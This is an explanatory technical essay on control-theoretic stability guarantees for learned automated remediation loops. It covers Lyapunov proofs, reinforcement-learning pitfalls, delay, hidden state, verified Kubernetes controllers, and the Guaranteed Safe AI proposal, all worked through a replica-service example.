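# Control-theoretic stability guarantees for learned automated remediation loops

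## Remediation loops, feedback and stability

An automated remediation loop is software that repairs a running computer system without waiting for a person. It measures the system, decides whether something is wrong, acts, and measures again. It takes the same actions an on-call engineer would, such as restarting a process, routing traffic around a bad machine, rejecting some requests, adding capacity, or undoing a recent release. Such loops have been common for years. In most of them, an engineer wrote the rule that picks the action, but in some newer ones a component trained on data picks it.

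Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics that studies feedback, in which a system's measured condition determines the next action taken on it. Its best-known results are proofs that a feedback loop will return a disturbed system to the condition its designers wanted. Those proofs start from equations for the system and a formula for the controller.

### One loop from start to finish

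Suppose a web service runs as 100 identical copies, or replicas, behind a load balancer that divides incoming requests among them. The replicas are managed by Kubernetes, the most widely deployed software for this purpose. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares the software's control loops to a thermostat. Someone sets a desired state, here 100 working replicas, and the controller acts to bring the current state closer to it.

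The measurement is a health check, a small request that a healthy replica answers promptly. By default, Kubernetes sends one every ten seconds, allows one second for the answer and acts after three failures in a row, according to *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes*. It kills and restarts a replica that fails its liveness check, but leaves one that fails its readiness check running and sends it no traffic until it passes. When one replica freezes, the other 99 take over its share of the requests after roughly 20 to 30 seconds, and traffic returns to it once it has restarted and passed its checks. The bug that froze it is still there, and Kubernetes acknowledges that restarting a container does not fix the application inside it. Amazon's cloud, AWS, runs a similar loop on virtual machines, in which its scaling service replaces any machine that has stopped running or whose status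 is impaired, according to AWS's *REL11-BP03 Automate healing on all layers*.

All this works so well with one replica down that users rarely notice, but it can do harm when many are down at once. Suppose each replica can answer 100 requests per second and users send 8,000. With 100 replicas, each receives 80. With 20 replicas out, the remaining 80 run exactly at their limit. With 21 out, each of the remaining 79 receives just over 101 requests per second and starts to fall behind. When a replica's health checks time out as a result, the loop removes it too. AWS's *Failure Management* describes this as a "downward spiral" and offers operators a choice between long check intervals, which keep slow servers in service, and short ones, which remove bad servers quickly. Amazon's load balancer also sends traffic to all servers, but only after every one has failed its check, according to AWS's *Health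 checks for your target groups*.

A remediation loop can also oscillate. Cloudsoft's *Consequences of bad health checks in AWS Application Load Balancer* describes an application whose health check required an answer from the database. Under very heavy load the database slowed down and the checks timed out, so the load balancer removed the application servers and the autoscaler replaced them, leaving the application unavailable for a few minutes. The database then had no load, so the checks passed, the servers came back, and the cycle began again. Each cycle took less than the 15 minutes of downtime needed to page an engineer, so the loop triggered no alarm.

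### Where learning enters

Engineers wrote by hand every rule described so far. A trained component can play three roles in such a loop, and how much of the existing mathematics still applies depends on the role.

A trained model can detect faults while a fixed rule chooses the response. For example, the model reads logs and response times and reports that replica 17 has failed, and the rule then restarts it. The model's mistakes enter the loop as false measurements, which control engineers have always had to deal with, and the model adds no new actions to the loop. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, ranks this kind of interpreting role as the easiest to certify because it is farthest from the action.

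A trained policy can set a number, most often how many replicas to run. Google's Autopilot does something close to this. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) note in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* that Autopilot combines statistics over a moving time window with a recommender trained on past data, and that controllers trained by trial and error have not reached production at scale after more than a decade of research. Numeric outputs suit control theory well because we can subtract one replica count from another, and so measure how much the controller's output changes when the measurement it receives changes slightly.

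A language-model agent can choose remediation commands. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes MicroRemed, a benchmark in which a model receives a description of a failure and must write an Ansible playbook, a script that reconfigures servers. The paper proposes treating these playbooks as untrusted code and running them first in a copy of the system. Microsoft made a product of this kind, the Azure SRE Agent, generally available in March 2026, and customers can configure it to act by itself, according to Reimling's *Hitzefrei for On-Call* (2026). Most pipelines still wait for a person's approval or confine the software to narrow rules, according to *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026). It is hard to prove guarantees about commands because no obvious scale measures how much their effects differ. Replacing "restart"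 with "delete", for example, changes one word but has a very different effect. Du and Chan find the weakest guarantees where the language model issues the actions itself.

### The vocabulary, in words and in symbols

The *state* is the set of facts about the system that, together with the action, determine what happens next. For the toy service it is one number, the count of replicas that are down. For a real service it would also include queue lengths, cache contents and any release in progress. The *action* is what the loop does, such as restarting ten replicas. A *disturbance* is any influence that the loop does not choose, such as a surge of users or a failed disk. The *controller* is the rule that turns a state into an action. People who train such rules call them policies.

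An *equilibrium* is a state that the loop stays in unless disturbed. One example is a hundred healthy replicas. Total collapse may be another, if every replica that restarts faces the full load alone and immediately fails. An equilibrium is *stable* if small disturbances cause only small deviations, and *asymptotically stable* if those deviations also die away. The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the loop returns to the equilibrium. For the toy service, this region runs from 0 to 20 replicas out of service. A *certificate* is a mathematical object that proves a property of a model of the loop once its conditions have been checked.

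Now in symbols. Write x(t) for the state at step t, measured as a deviation from the desired state, so that x = 0 is where the loop should be. Write u(t) for the action and w(t) for the disturbance. The system follows

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)),

and the controller is a function π with u(t) = π(x(t)). Put π into f, set the disturbance to zero, and one function remains: x(t+1) = F(x(t)). The definitions in Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, then read as follows, with ‖x‖ for the size of x.

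- The point 0 is an equilibrium if F(0) = 0.
- It is stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x(0)‖ < δ implies ‖x(t)‖ < ε at every later step.
- It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and δ can also be small enough that x(t) tends to 0.

The customer first names a tolerance ε, and the engineer must then find a δ, a limit on the initial push that keeps the system within that tolerance. For the region of attraction, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, require a trajectory that starts in the set to stay in it at every step as well as converge.

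The Kubernetes maintainers do not promise stability. They write that a cluster may be one that "never reaches a stable state", and that this does not matter as long as the controllers are running and can make useful changes. That is reasonable for a cluster whose load changes every second, since it has no fixed state to settle into. But in Cloudsoft's incident, the system as a whole was not protected even though the controllers were running throughout and each change would have looked useful judged only by the goal of the component that made it.

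### Lyapunov's method

In 1892, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found the standard way to prove that a loop returns to its goal from every state in a set, even if the set is infinite. One chooses a function V that measures how far the state is from the goal and shows that the loop makes V smaller at each step.

The simplest example has one variable. Let x be the shortfall in replicas, and let the controller restore a fraction K of the shortfall in each cycle:

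x(t+1) = x(t) − K x(t) = (1 − K) x(t).

Take V(x) = x², which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. After one step V equals (1 − K)² x², so the change in V is

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) = −K(2 − K) x(t)².

For any K between 0 and 2, this is negative at every x except 0. At K = 0.5, V falls to a quarter of its value at each step. A shortfall of 20 becomes 10, then 5, while V goes from 400 to 100 to 25. At K = 1.5, V also falls to a quarter at each step, but the loop overcorrects, so a shortfall of 20 becomes a surplus of 10 and then a shortfall of 5. At K = 2, the loop alternates between 20 short and 20 over, and V stays at 400, so the loop is stable but not asymptotically stable. When K is greater than 2, each correction leaves a larger error than the one before.

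The inequality implies convergence, so there is no need to compute a trajectory. V falls at every step and cannot go below zero, so it must approach some limit c. If c were positive, x² would always be at least c, and each step would lower V by at least K(2 − K)c, which is 0.75c at K = 0.5. V would then eventually fall below zero, which is impossible, so c is zero and x tends to 0. Bof and colleagues prove the general theorem in the same way. If F satisfies a mild smoothness condition and V is continuous, zero at the goal, positive elsewhere and strictly smaller after every step from any other state, then the goal is asymptotically stable. If V never rises but does not always fall, the theorem guarantees only stability.

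The shortcut saves little work in this example because the solution x(t) = (1 − K)ᵗ x(0) is easy to write down. It is more useful when F contains a neural network and no such formula exists. The test is still a single inequality about one step. It must hold at every state in the set, but checking it doesn't require computing trajectories beyond that step.

A Lyapunov function can also identify a region of attraction. Berkenkamp and colleagues show that if V decreases from every state with V(x) ≤ c, other than the goal, then all those states return to the goal. In the toy service, assume that restarts bring back half of the missing replicas per cycle as long as the others can carry the load. V then decreases from any shortfall up to 20, so the states with V ≤ 400 form a region of attraction. At a shortfall of 21, the remaining replicas start to fail and V rises from 441, so the proof no longer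 applies and the service stops recovering. The proof also relies on a simplified model that allows half a replica. A real controller that rounded its corrections down would compute a correction of one half at a shortfall of 1, do nothing, and stay one replica short permanently.

Finding V is the hard part. A failed search doesn't show that no V exists, since an untried function might work. Bof and colleagues prove a partial converse: for smooth systems whose deviations shrink exponentially, a Lyapunov function always exists near the goal. But knowing that it exists is little help in finding it. Much recent work therefore trains a neural network as V and checks the inequality afterwards. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) covers the certificates commonly learned this way: Lyapunov functions; barrier functions, which are used to keep the state inside a safe set; and contraction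 metrics, which show that neighbouring trajectories converge.

### Why a high reward is not a proof

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each step the controller receives a state and takes an action, and the system, usually a simulator, moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. An autoscaler might lose reward for slow responses and for every replica it runs. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The resulting policy has a high average score on the situations that came up in training, but the procedure doesn't check whether the state returns to an equilibrium.

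A policy with the best possible score can still be unstable, even when the cost penalises large states. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) repeats a small counterexample from earlier work. The system is x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), which doubles its deviation if left alone, and each step costs x² + u². The optimal policy is stable only if the discount factor γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.2, the paper's formula gives a loop in which x grows by 38% per step. From x = 1, the action u = −2 would bring the state to zero in one step at a cost of 5. A perfect learner would instead let the state grow without bound, because the total discounted cost is then only about 2.24: the cost of a step grows 1.91-fold each time, while the discount divides it by five.

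In the same example, the discounted total future cost nearly doubles at every step, so it cannot serve as a Lyapunov function. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the total future cost is a Lyapunov function whenever costs are positive away from the goal, but the identity they rely on contains no discount.

A discount factor γ of 0.2 is low, and for linear systems with quadratic costs, a value close enough to 1 always restores stability. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) reaches a matching result in continuous time, where a policy becomes myopic if it discounts the future too quickly. How close to 1 γ must be depends on the system, and raising it can sometimes make a stable system unstable. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-variable system whose optimal controller is unstable for γ between 0.02 and 0.12 and stable on either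 side.

Designers can also include stability in the reward. *Learning to Remember* (2026), on autoscaling for small servers near the user, adds a penalty for instability because low latency and low oscillation are conflicting goals. The penalty discourages swings on average but does not bound any particular swing.

Averages also hide rare disasters. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used 300,000 episodes to train a simulated humanoid to stand. The trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing with fewer episodes than that would probably have found no failures. They point out that a tester needs at least 1/ε trials to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. A remediation loop that ran every ten seconds and failed once in 110,000 cycles would fail about every 13 days.

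A learned controller's score means little unless it is compared with a fair baseline. Khilji and colleagues re-ran a much-cited learned autoscaler with measurements that arrived ten seconds late. It beat the simple threshold rule bundled with its simulator by 965 cost units, but it beat an equivalent of Kubernetes' autoscaler by only 23 on the same workload with the same delay. When measurements arrived promptly, the Kubernetes equivalent had the lower cost.

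A Lyapunov function avoids the sampling problem because its inequality covers every state in the set, including those that no test visited. But the inequality is proved only for the function F that someone wrote down. In the toy loop, F was one line of algebra. On live infrastructure, F contains a trained network instead of a controller formula, and a system for which nobody has complete equations. The question is which proofs still hold after both changes.

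## Choosing the property to guarantee

A guarantee about a remediation loop has three parts: a model of the system, a property the loop should have, and a proof that the loop has it in the model. In the replica example, the model was the equation for the shortfall, the property was asymptotic stability, and the proof was the Lyapunov calculation. The choice of property matters as much as the proof, because a loop may recover fully from one burst of failures and still never settle while failures keep arriving. A certifier therefore has to choose the property before looking for a proof.

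### The same form, proposed for AI in general

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed this three-part form as a route to safe AI of every kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They call the parts a world model, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that other people can audit. Without a world model, a proof can only cover properties of the outputs themselves, such as "the agent never issues a delete command". Proving a property of outcomes, such as "the service keeps at least 80 working replicas", requires a model of the service.

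Critics consider the world model the weak part. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that for anything in the physical world they can at best cover a rough approximation over a short period. For example, engineers proved that the software of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail because of internal bugs, but not that the lander would land. One analysis attributed only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches reality.

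Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A model can also include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in it for n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a loop that acts every ten seconds, with ε at one in a million, this bound is 99.1% over a day but only 4% over a year. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore defends guarantees with short time limits, after which the system must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

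The same post argues that a model need not be exact if it allows for everything the real system might do. A model of the replica service could let any number of replicas from 0 to 10 fail in each cycle, and the proof would cover every case. The post also recommends a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and hands control to a more conservative policy when they diverge. One commenter replied that monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks.

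The commenter's other complaint, that nobody will find models both broad enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful, is harder to answer. A model that allows at most 10 failures per cycle is narrow enough to prove something about, but one power cut can exceed that limit by taking out a third of a fleet. Raising the limit to 100 makes the model true but rules out the proof, since no controller can keep a service running if all its replicas may fail at every step. Infrastructure is still an easier case than Dickson's hardest ones, such as predicting what a new virus does to a human body, because engineers wrote most of the software involved and can measure it every few seconds.

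The UK research agency ARIA funds a programme built on this agenda. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced a shift from assuring the control of physical systems to a broader toolkit that also covers software and hardware. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) addresses the modelling problem by proposing agents that learn world models with a measurable error. By May 2026, Ammann expected AI to do much of the proof search (*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan). People would then have to trust and audit the specifications and the assumptions around them. If that is right, choosing the property will become a larger share of a certifier's work as proofs take less effort.

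### Returning to the goal

Asymptotic stability guarantees that the replica service gets back to 100 working replicas after losing up to 20. Its definition assumes no further disturbance once the loop starts to recover. Machines in a large fleet keep failing, so that assumption doesn't hold and the shortfall never settles at exactly zero. The definition also sets no deadline, so a loop that took a week to recover would satisfy it.

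For systems with random disturbances, Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, replace the single goal with a target set G, such as "at least 95 working replicas". With d(x, G) for the distance from the state to the set, they require that, from every starting state,

P[ d(x(t), G) → 0 as t → ∞ ] = 1.

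Reaching the set is easier than staying in it. Earlier work assumed that the system could not leave the target set once inside, which is unrealistic even for a pendulum balanced upright, since a small push can tip it over. Ansaripour and colleagues drop that assumption by also requiring V to fall on average in part of the target set. After each return, the chance of leaving again is at most some p below 1, so the chance of leaving N times is at most pᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows.

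Their certificate needs a limit on how far the state can move in one step. Outside the target, V must be greater than its value at any state the system could reach in one step from an inner region. If a power cut can take out all 100 replicas at once, the system can reach every state in one step from the inner region, so no V meets the condition.

*Input-to-state stability*, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, allows disturbances to continue. Let W be the size of the largest disturbance so far. The property requires

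‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + ρ(W),

where β shrinks to zero as t grows, and ρ is zero at W = 0 and grows with W. The effect of the starting state fades, and what remains depends only on the disturbances. If the disturbances stop, the remaining deviation fades too.

Suppose the replica loop restores half the shortfall per cycle while w(t) further replicas fail, so that x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + w(t). Adding up the effects of past failures gives

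|x(t)| ≤ 0.5ᵗ |x(0)| + 2W.

With at most 5 failures per cycle, the shortfall ends up no higher than about 10. With at most 10 failures per cycle, a shortfall that starts at 20 or below never exceeds 20, and the remaining replicas can carry the load. With 11 failures in every cycle, the shortfall in a healthy service rises to 11, 16.5, 19.25 and then 20.6, so overload begins in the fourth cycle and the equation no longer describes the service. The guarantee therefore holds only for limited disturbances. A certifier should also ask for the function ρ, because a loop with ρ(W) = 50W is input-to-state stable too, but its guarantee would allow a shortfall of 50 replicas from a single failure per cycle.

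### Safe sets, deadlines and queues

Operators often care less about the exact goal than about never crossing some line. For a set S of safe states, the property is

x(0) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for every t ≥ 0.

As with a Lyapunov function, it is enough to check a single step. From every state in S, and for every disturbance the model allows, the next state must also lie in S. For the replica service, S could be all states with at most 20 replicas missing. A safety filter can enforce such a condition on a learned controller by changing or blocking its actions. However, the property doesn't require improvement, so a service that stays 20 replicas short for a year satisfies it.

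When failures are random, this guarantee holds only with some probability. In *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025) prove that if V does not rise on average anywhere in the region V < c, the system stays in that region forever with probability at least 1 − V(x(0))/c. With V = x² and c = 400, the bound is 99% for an initial shortfall of 2 and 75% for an initial shortfall of 10.

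In their model, the randomness vanishes at the goal, but a replica can fail even when all the others are healthy. If each cycle has a one-in-a-million chance of losing more than 20 replicas at once, the service will eventually leave the safe set, whatever the controller does. At ten seconds per cycle, this takes at most 116 days on average. A useful safety guarantee for such a service therefore needs a time limit.

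A *reach-avoid* property includes one. It names a goal set G, a set U of harmful states and a deadline of N steps, and requires that

for some T ≤ N, x(T) ∈ G, and x(t) ∉ U for every t ≤ T.

From a shortfall of 20, the replica loop gets below 1 in five cycles without exceeding 20. This kind of property matches how engineers think about an incident, which has a start, a deadline and a list of things the repair must not break. But the property ends at T, so the loop still meets its specification if the original bug freezes the same replica a minute later.

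Requests waiting in a queue need a different treatment, because arrivals are random and the queue has no natural upper limit. The standard tool is *Foster–Lyapunov drift*. One chooses a non-negative function V and a finite set C of acceptable states, and shows that for some ε > 0

E[ V(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x ] ≤ V(x) − ε for every x outside C,

while the expected value of V after one step from inside C stays finite. The queue then returns to C in an average time of at most V(x)/ε from any state x outside it. Ansaripour and colleagues build on a condition of the same form for learned controllers.

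In this example, V is the number of waiting requests and each step lasts one second. If 8,000 requests arrive per second on average and 100 replicas each answer 100 per second, a long queue shrinks by an average of 2,000 requests per second (a drift of −2,000), so a backlog of 60,000 returns to a normal level within 30 seconds on average. With 85 replicas, the drift is −500 and the bound rises to two minutes. With 80, the drift is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

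A drift condition guarantees little for individual users. The average can be finite while some users wait far too long, and many of them will give up before their answer arrives. If they retry, the arrival rate rises and the calculation no longer applies. This can lead to a metastable failure, in which the system stays degraded after the trigger is gone.

### Eventually stable reconciliation

Most of these properties need a distance or an average, and many repairs change configurations that have neither. For such cases, Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Anvil* (2024), defined *eventually stable reconciliation*. They proved it for three Kubernetes controllers, which manage the coordination service ZooKeeper, the message broker RabbitMQ and the logging service FluentBit. In temporal logic, where □ means "from now on" and ◇ means "at some point", the property is

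for every description d: □( □desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d) ).

Here desire(d) is true while d is the state the operator has requested, and match(d) is true when the cluster matches d. If the request ever stops changing, the cluster must eventually match it and keep matching it. This is close to asymptotic stability, except that it doesn't measure distance from the target state. The formula sets no deadline and requires nothing while the request keeps changing.

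The property rules out a common kind of bug. A ZooKeeper controller creates a network service, then a configuration, then the servers. In one faulty design, if the controller crashes after creating the service, it restarts, sees that the service exists, assumes that the configuration does too, and never creates it. In 16 popular controllers, earlier testing tools had found 70 bugs that kept a cluster from ever reaching the requested state, which was 69% of all the bugs those tools detected.

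The proof depends on assumptions about the environment:

- Any action that remains possible eventually happens. Logicians call this weak fairness.
- The controller may crash and lose its memory, and its requests may fail, any number of times, but these faults eventually stop.
- Kubernetes' own controllers eventually stop updating certain shared objects for long enough to let the verified controller's update through.

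The proof assumes that faults eventually stop, because otherwise the environment could reboot the controller at every step. On a live system, faults keep occurring, so in practice the result means that the controller will finish its work in any quiet period that lasts long enough, though the proof doesn't establish how long that is. Input-to-state stability is more informative here because it bounds the deviation while faults continue. *KUBEDIRECT* (2026), a redesign of Kubernetes for short-lived workloads, uses a more realistic assumption for a similar convergence result. All its controllers must repeatedly be connected at the same time, each time for long enough to pass one round of messages, but connections may keep failing forever.

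Sun and colleagues spent about two person-months on the ZooKeeper convergence proof, including working out a general strategy, and about two person-weeks on the other two. Including the programming, each controller took around 2.5 person-months. The three contain 3,940 lines of executable code and 23,975 lines of proof, and a laptop checks each controller's proof in under three minutes. Maintenance took less work than these totals suggest. The team added 28 features to the FluentBit controller, and each took less than a day and 47 changed lines on average, including the proof.

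The verification also revealed bugs that extensive testing had missed. In one, two RabbitMQ clusters could give their network services the same name, and the controller would then change the shared object back and forth forever. The official RabbitMQ controller had the same bug.

The critics' point about world models also held in practice. After the proofs were complete, functional tests found one bug in the verified ZooKeeper controller. The team's model of ZooKeeper's interface left out misconfigured servers, which can keep running while refusing all writes, and the controller got stuck when it encountered one. The team corrected the model, the code and the proof. A certifier who accepts such a proof also accepts the model of the environment, the interface descriptions, the compiler and the proof checker.

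All three controllers are hand-written, deterministic programs with no learned components, and the proof follows each one step by step. The property would also make sense for a learned controller, but a trained network has no comparable steps for a proof to follow. *Transforming the Hybrid Cloud for Emerging AI Workloads* (2024) outlines a plan to replace existing Kubernetes controllers with verified ones and then verify several together. It names code and policies written by language models as a key challenge.

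Some of that work has begun. Sun (2025) expanded the approach into a dissertation. According to the project description copied by Ecosyste.ms, the team was verifying more controllers by May 2025, including some built into Kubernetes. Much remains to be fixed. In *Who Watches the Watchers?*, Gu, Tang and colleagues (2026) analysed 412 real failures in thirteen programs of this kind. *Garen* (2026) examined 51 consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers and found that many remained unresolved, partly because maintainers rejected fixes that would slow the software down or break compatibility.

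AI may lower the cost of the proofs. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested language models on proofs for verified systems software, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 94% of the tasks. The Anvil controllers were the hardest project. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 41% of the Anvil tasks that came without helper lemmas, at an average cost of $96 per task.

### Wrong targets and idle loops

A convergence proof can show that a loop approaches its target even if the target is wrong. Suppose a learned autoscaler underestimates demand and sets a target of 60 replicas when the service needs at least 80. A loop that closes half the gap per cycle goes from 100 replicas to 80, then 70, then 65. The squared distance to the target falls from 1,600 to 400 to 100 to 25, as a Lyapunov proof requires, but users start to see failures in the second cycle, when the count drops below 80. At 60 replicas, each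 would receive 133 requests per second but could answer only 100.

Eventually stable reconciliation has the same weakness. In the ZooKeeper proof, match(d) compares the operator's request with records in Kubernetes' data store. If the operator types 3 instead of 30, the proof still holds, and the cluster will settle on 3. The records can also match the request while users get no answers. A certifier can reduce this risk by defining the target by what users notice, such as the share of user requests answered within a second, but the model must then include the load.

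Safety conditions can fail in the opposite way, because a loop that never acts may satisfy them. Besides convergence, Sun and colleagues proved that their RabbitMQ controller never reduces the number of replicas, since doing so could lose data. A controller that did nothing would also satisfy this condition. Similarly, a reasonable rule for the replica service might forbid restarting more than ten replicas at once. With 30 replicas down, an idle loop would satisfy that rule while the other 70 each received 114 requests per second and fell further behind.

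An outcome-based rule such as "at least 80 replicas working" is better, but it doesn't fully solve this. The safe-set property applies only if the service starts in the safe set, so once the service is down, every loop satisfies it, including an idle one. Limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, which Ammann gives as an example of a specification, doesn't help either. An idle loop always meets that limit, even during an outage, when doing nothing prolongs the harm. A remediation loop needs both a safety condition and a requirement to recover, preferably by a deadline.

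The table pairs common repairs with properties that suit them, using the replica service for the examples.

| Repair action | Suitable property | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart failed replicas | Input-to-state stability | With up to 10 failures per cycle, the shortfall never passes 20 | Larger bursts of failures |
| Route traffic around bad machines | Safe set, plus a requirement to recover | No working replica receives more than 100 requests per second | Load too high for the machines that remain |
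| Reject some requests | Foster–Lyapunov drift | Accepted requests arrive more slowly than the replicas answer them | Users whose requests the loop rejects |
| Add capacity | Asymptotic stability | After a lasting rise in load, the replica count settles at the new target | A target that is too low, or load that keeps changing |
| Undo a release | Reach-avoid with a deadline | The old version serves all traffic within 15 minutes, with at least 80 replicas working throughout | Faults that the release did not cause |
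| Recreate missing configuration | Eventually stable reconciliation | The cluster's records come to match the request and stay matched | How long it takes, and whether the request was right |

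## Modelling the live system: delay, hidden state and error

A guarantee holds for the equations in its proof, so the certifier's next task is to write equations that the live system really follows.

### Writing the equations

The loop that replaces failed replicas runs once every ten seconds. The first step in modelling it is to choose the state. The shortfall x is a sufficient state only if the replicas are interchangeable, the measurement is current and replacements start immediately. Otherwise, the same action can lead to different results from the same shortfall.

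The equations should describe what each action does in practice, which may be less than the command specifies. For example, a restart may take 40 seconds or fail one time in twenty. The disturbance needs a limit, such as "at most 10 failures per cycle", and the guarantee has to include this limit.

The time step also matters, because the system runs without correction between actions. In *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, Guo gives a rule for a system whose dynamics are unknown, except that they change the state x at a rate of at most L|x| + c. The controller acts every h seconds and holds its action in between. If Lh is below log 4, about 1.39, a single controller can stabilise every such system. If Lh is above 7.53, every controller fails on at least one of them. Guo did not settle what happens between these two values. For a backlog that can grow by 10% of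 its size per second, L is 0.1. Acting every 10 seconds gives Lh = 1, which is low enough for a controller to guarantee stability, while acting every 80 seconds gives Lh = 8, which is too high for any controller to guarantee it.

### Late measurements

With Kubernetes' default settings, a frozen replica counts as failed only after 20 to 30 seconds, or two to three steps of this loop. The controller therefore corrects an old shortfall:

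x(t+1) = x(t) − K x(t−d),

where d is the delay in steps. The stability limit for this equation goes back to Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, which appeared in a journal of population biology. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, restates it and proves a version for two variables. The loop is asymptotically stable exactly when

0 < K < 2 cos( dπ / (2d+1) ).

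| Delay d (steps) | Upper limit on K | Length of one oscillation at the limit (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 14 |

The formula comes from trying a solution of the form x(t) = λᵗ. This satisfies the equation when λᵈ⁺¹ − λᵈ + K = 0, and deviations die away if every root λ, real or complex, has size below 1. When K is small, every root is below that size. As K rises, the first root to reach size 1 does so at the angle π/(2d+1), and substituting that root into the equation gives the K in the formula.

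A gain of K = 0.5 is stable without delay, as the earlier Lyapunov proof established, but unstable with a delay of three steps. Suppose 20 replicas fail at once. For three cycles the measured shortfall is still zero, so the loop does nothing. It then orders 10 replacements in each of the next four cycles, 40 in total, because the measured shortfall is still 20 each time. The surplus peaks at 25, and the loop then overcorrects, leaving the service 30 replicas short after 15 cycles, well over the 20 it can lose without overload. Even without overload, the swings would keep growing by about 38% per oscillation.

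In the delayed loop, the shortfall x alone is no longer a state, so the earlier proof using V = x² no longer applies, though its algebra was right. Five cycles after the failure the shortfall is zero, yet one cycle later there is a surplus of 10. The state has to include the last four shortfalls, and a Lyapunov function has to depend on all of them.

One remedy is to lower the gain. At K = 0.2 the loop is stable, but it takes eight cycles instead of five to bring a shortfall of 20 below 1, and it then overshoots by about four replicas. Measuring more often helps little if the lag in seconds stays the same. With a lag of 30 seconds and a measurement every second, d is 30 and the limit on K is about 0.05 per second. That is about 0.5 per ten seconds, close to the 0.45 in the table.

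A better remedy is to keep count of outstanding orders. After ordering 10 replacements, the controller subtracts them from the measured 20 and orders only 5 more. Once the first measurement arrives, this loop follows the same path as the loop without delay, so the limits in the table apply only to controllers that act on the late measurement alone. However, the count is only as accurate as the model of what the orders do. If half the replacements fail to start, then until the measurements show the failures, the controller relies on replicas that don't exist.

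Delay is more dangerous when variables are coupled. Matsunaga covers a loop that corrects two quantities at once, where each correction also disturbs the other quantity. If these cross-effects are as strong as the direct effects and opposite in sign to each other, the limit on K at three steps of delay falls from 0.45 to about 0.16.

### Hidden state

Some facts that affect what happens next, such as whether caches are empty, do not appear in the measurements. Suppose 90 of 100 replicas are running, but 30 of them have just restarted with empty caches and can answer only 50 requests per second each instead of 100. The fleet can then answer 7,500 requests per second, but 8,000 arrive. The service is already overloaded, even though the shortfall of 10 replicas is well inside the region of attraction calculated earlier. Work in flight and requests waiting to retry can also make the service look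 safer than it is, and the retries will add to the load later.

Engineers can start measuring a hidden quantity, for example by counting how many requests each cache answers. They can also treat it as a disturbance and assume a limit on its size, or infer it from its effects. Guo shows when inference can work in a simple case. The system is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + u(t) + w(t+1),

where w is random noise and A switches between two values, A₁ and A₂, with probability p at each step. The controller sees x but never A. Feedback can keep the average of x² bounded exactly when

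(A₂ − A₁)² p(1 − p) < 1.

Suppose a deviation stays the same size each step in one mode (A₁ = 1) and quadruples in the other (A₂ = 4). If the mode switches every ten steps on average, the left side is 0.81 and a suitable controller exists. If it switches every five steps, the left side is 1.44 and no controller is suitable, however much it learns. Slower switching helps because it gives the controller more time to recognise the current mode from its effects and act accordingly.

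The classical way to infer hidden state is a Kalman filter, which combines a model with noisy measurements to estimate what the sensors don't cover. Engineers in the 1970s paired it with a controller that was optimal for a linear model and a quadratic cost. When such a controller could measure every state directly, the loop stayed stable in continuous time even if actions had half the effect the model predicted, or many times as much. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such margin is guaranteed once the controller relies on the filter's estimates.

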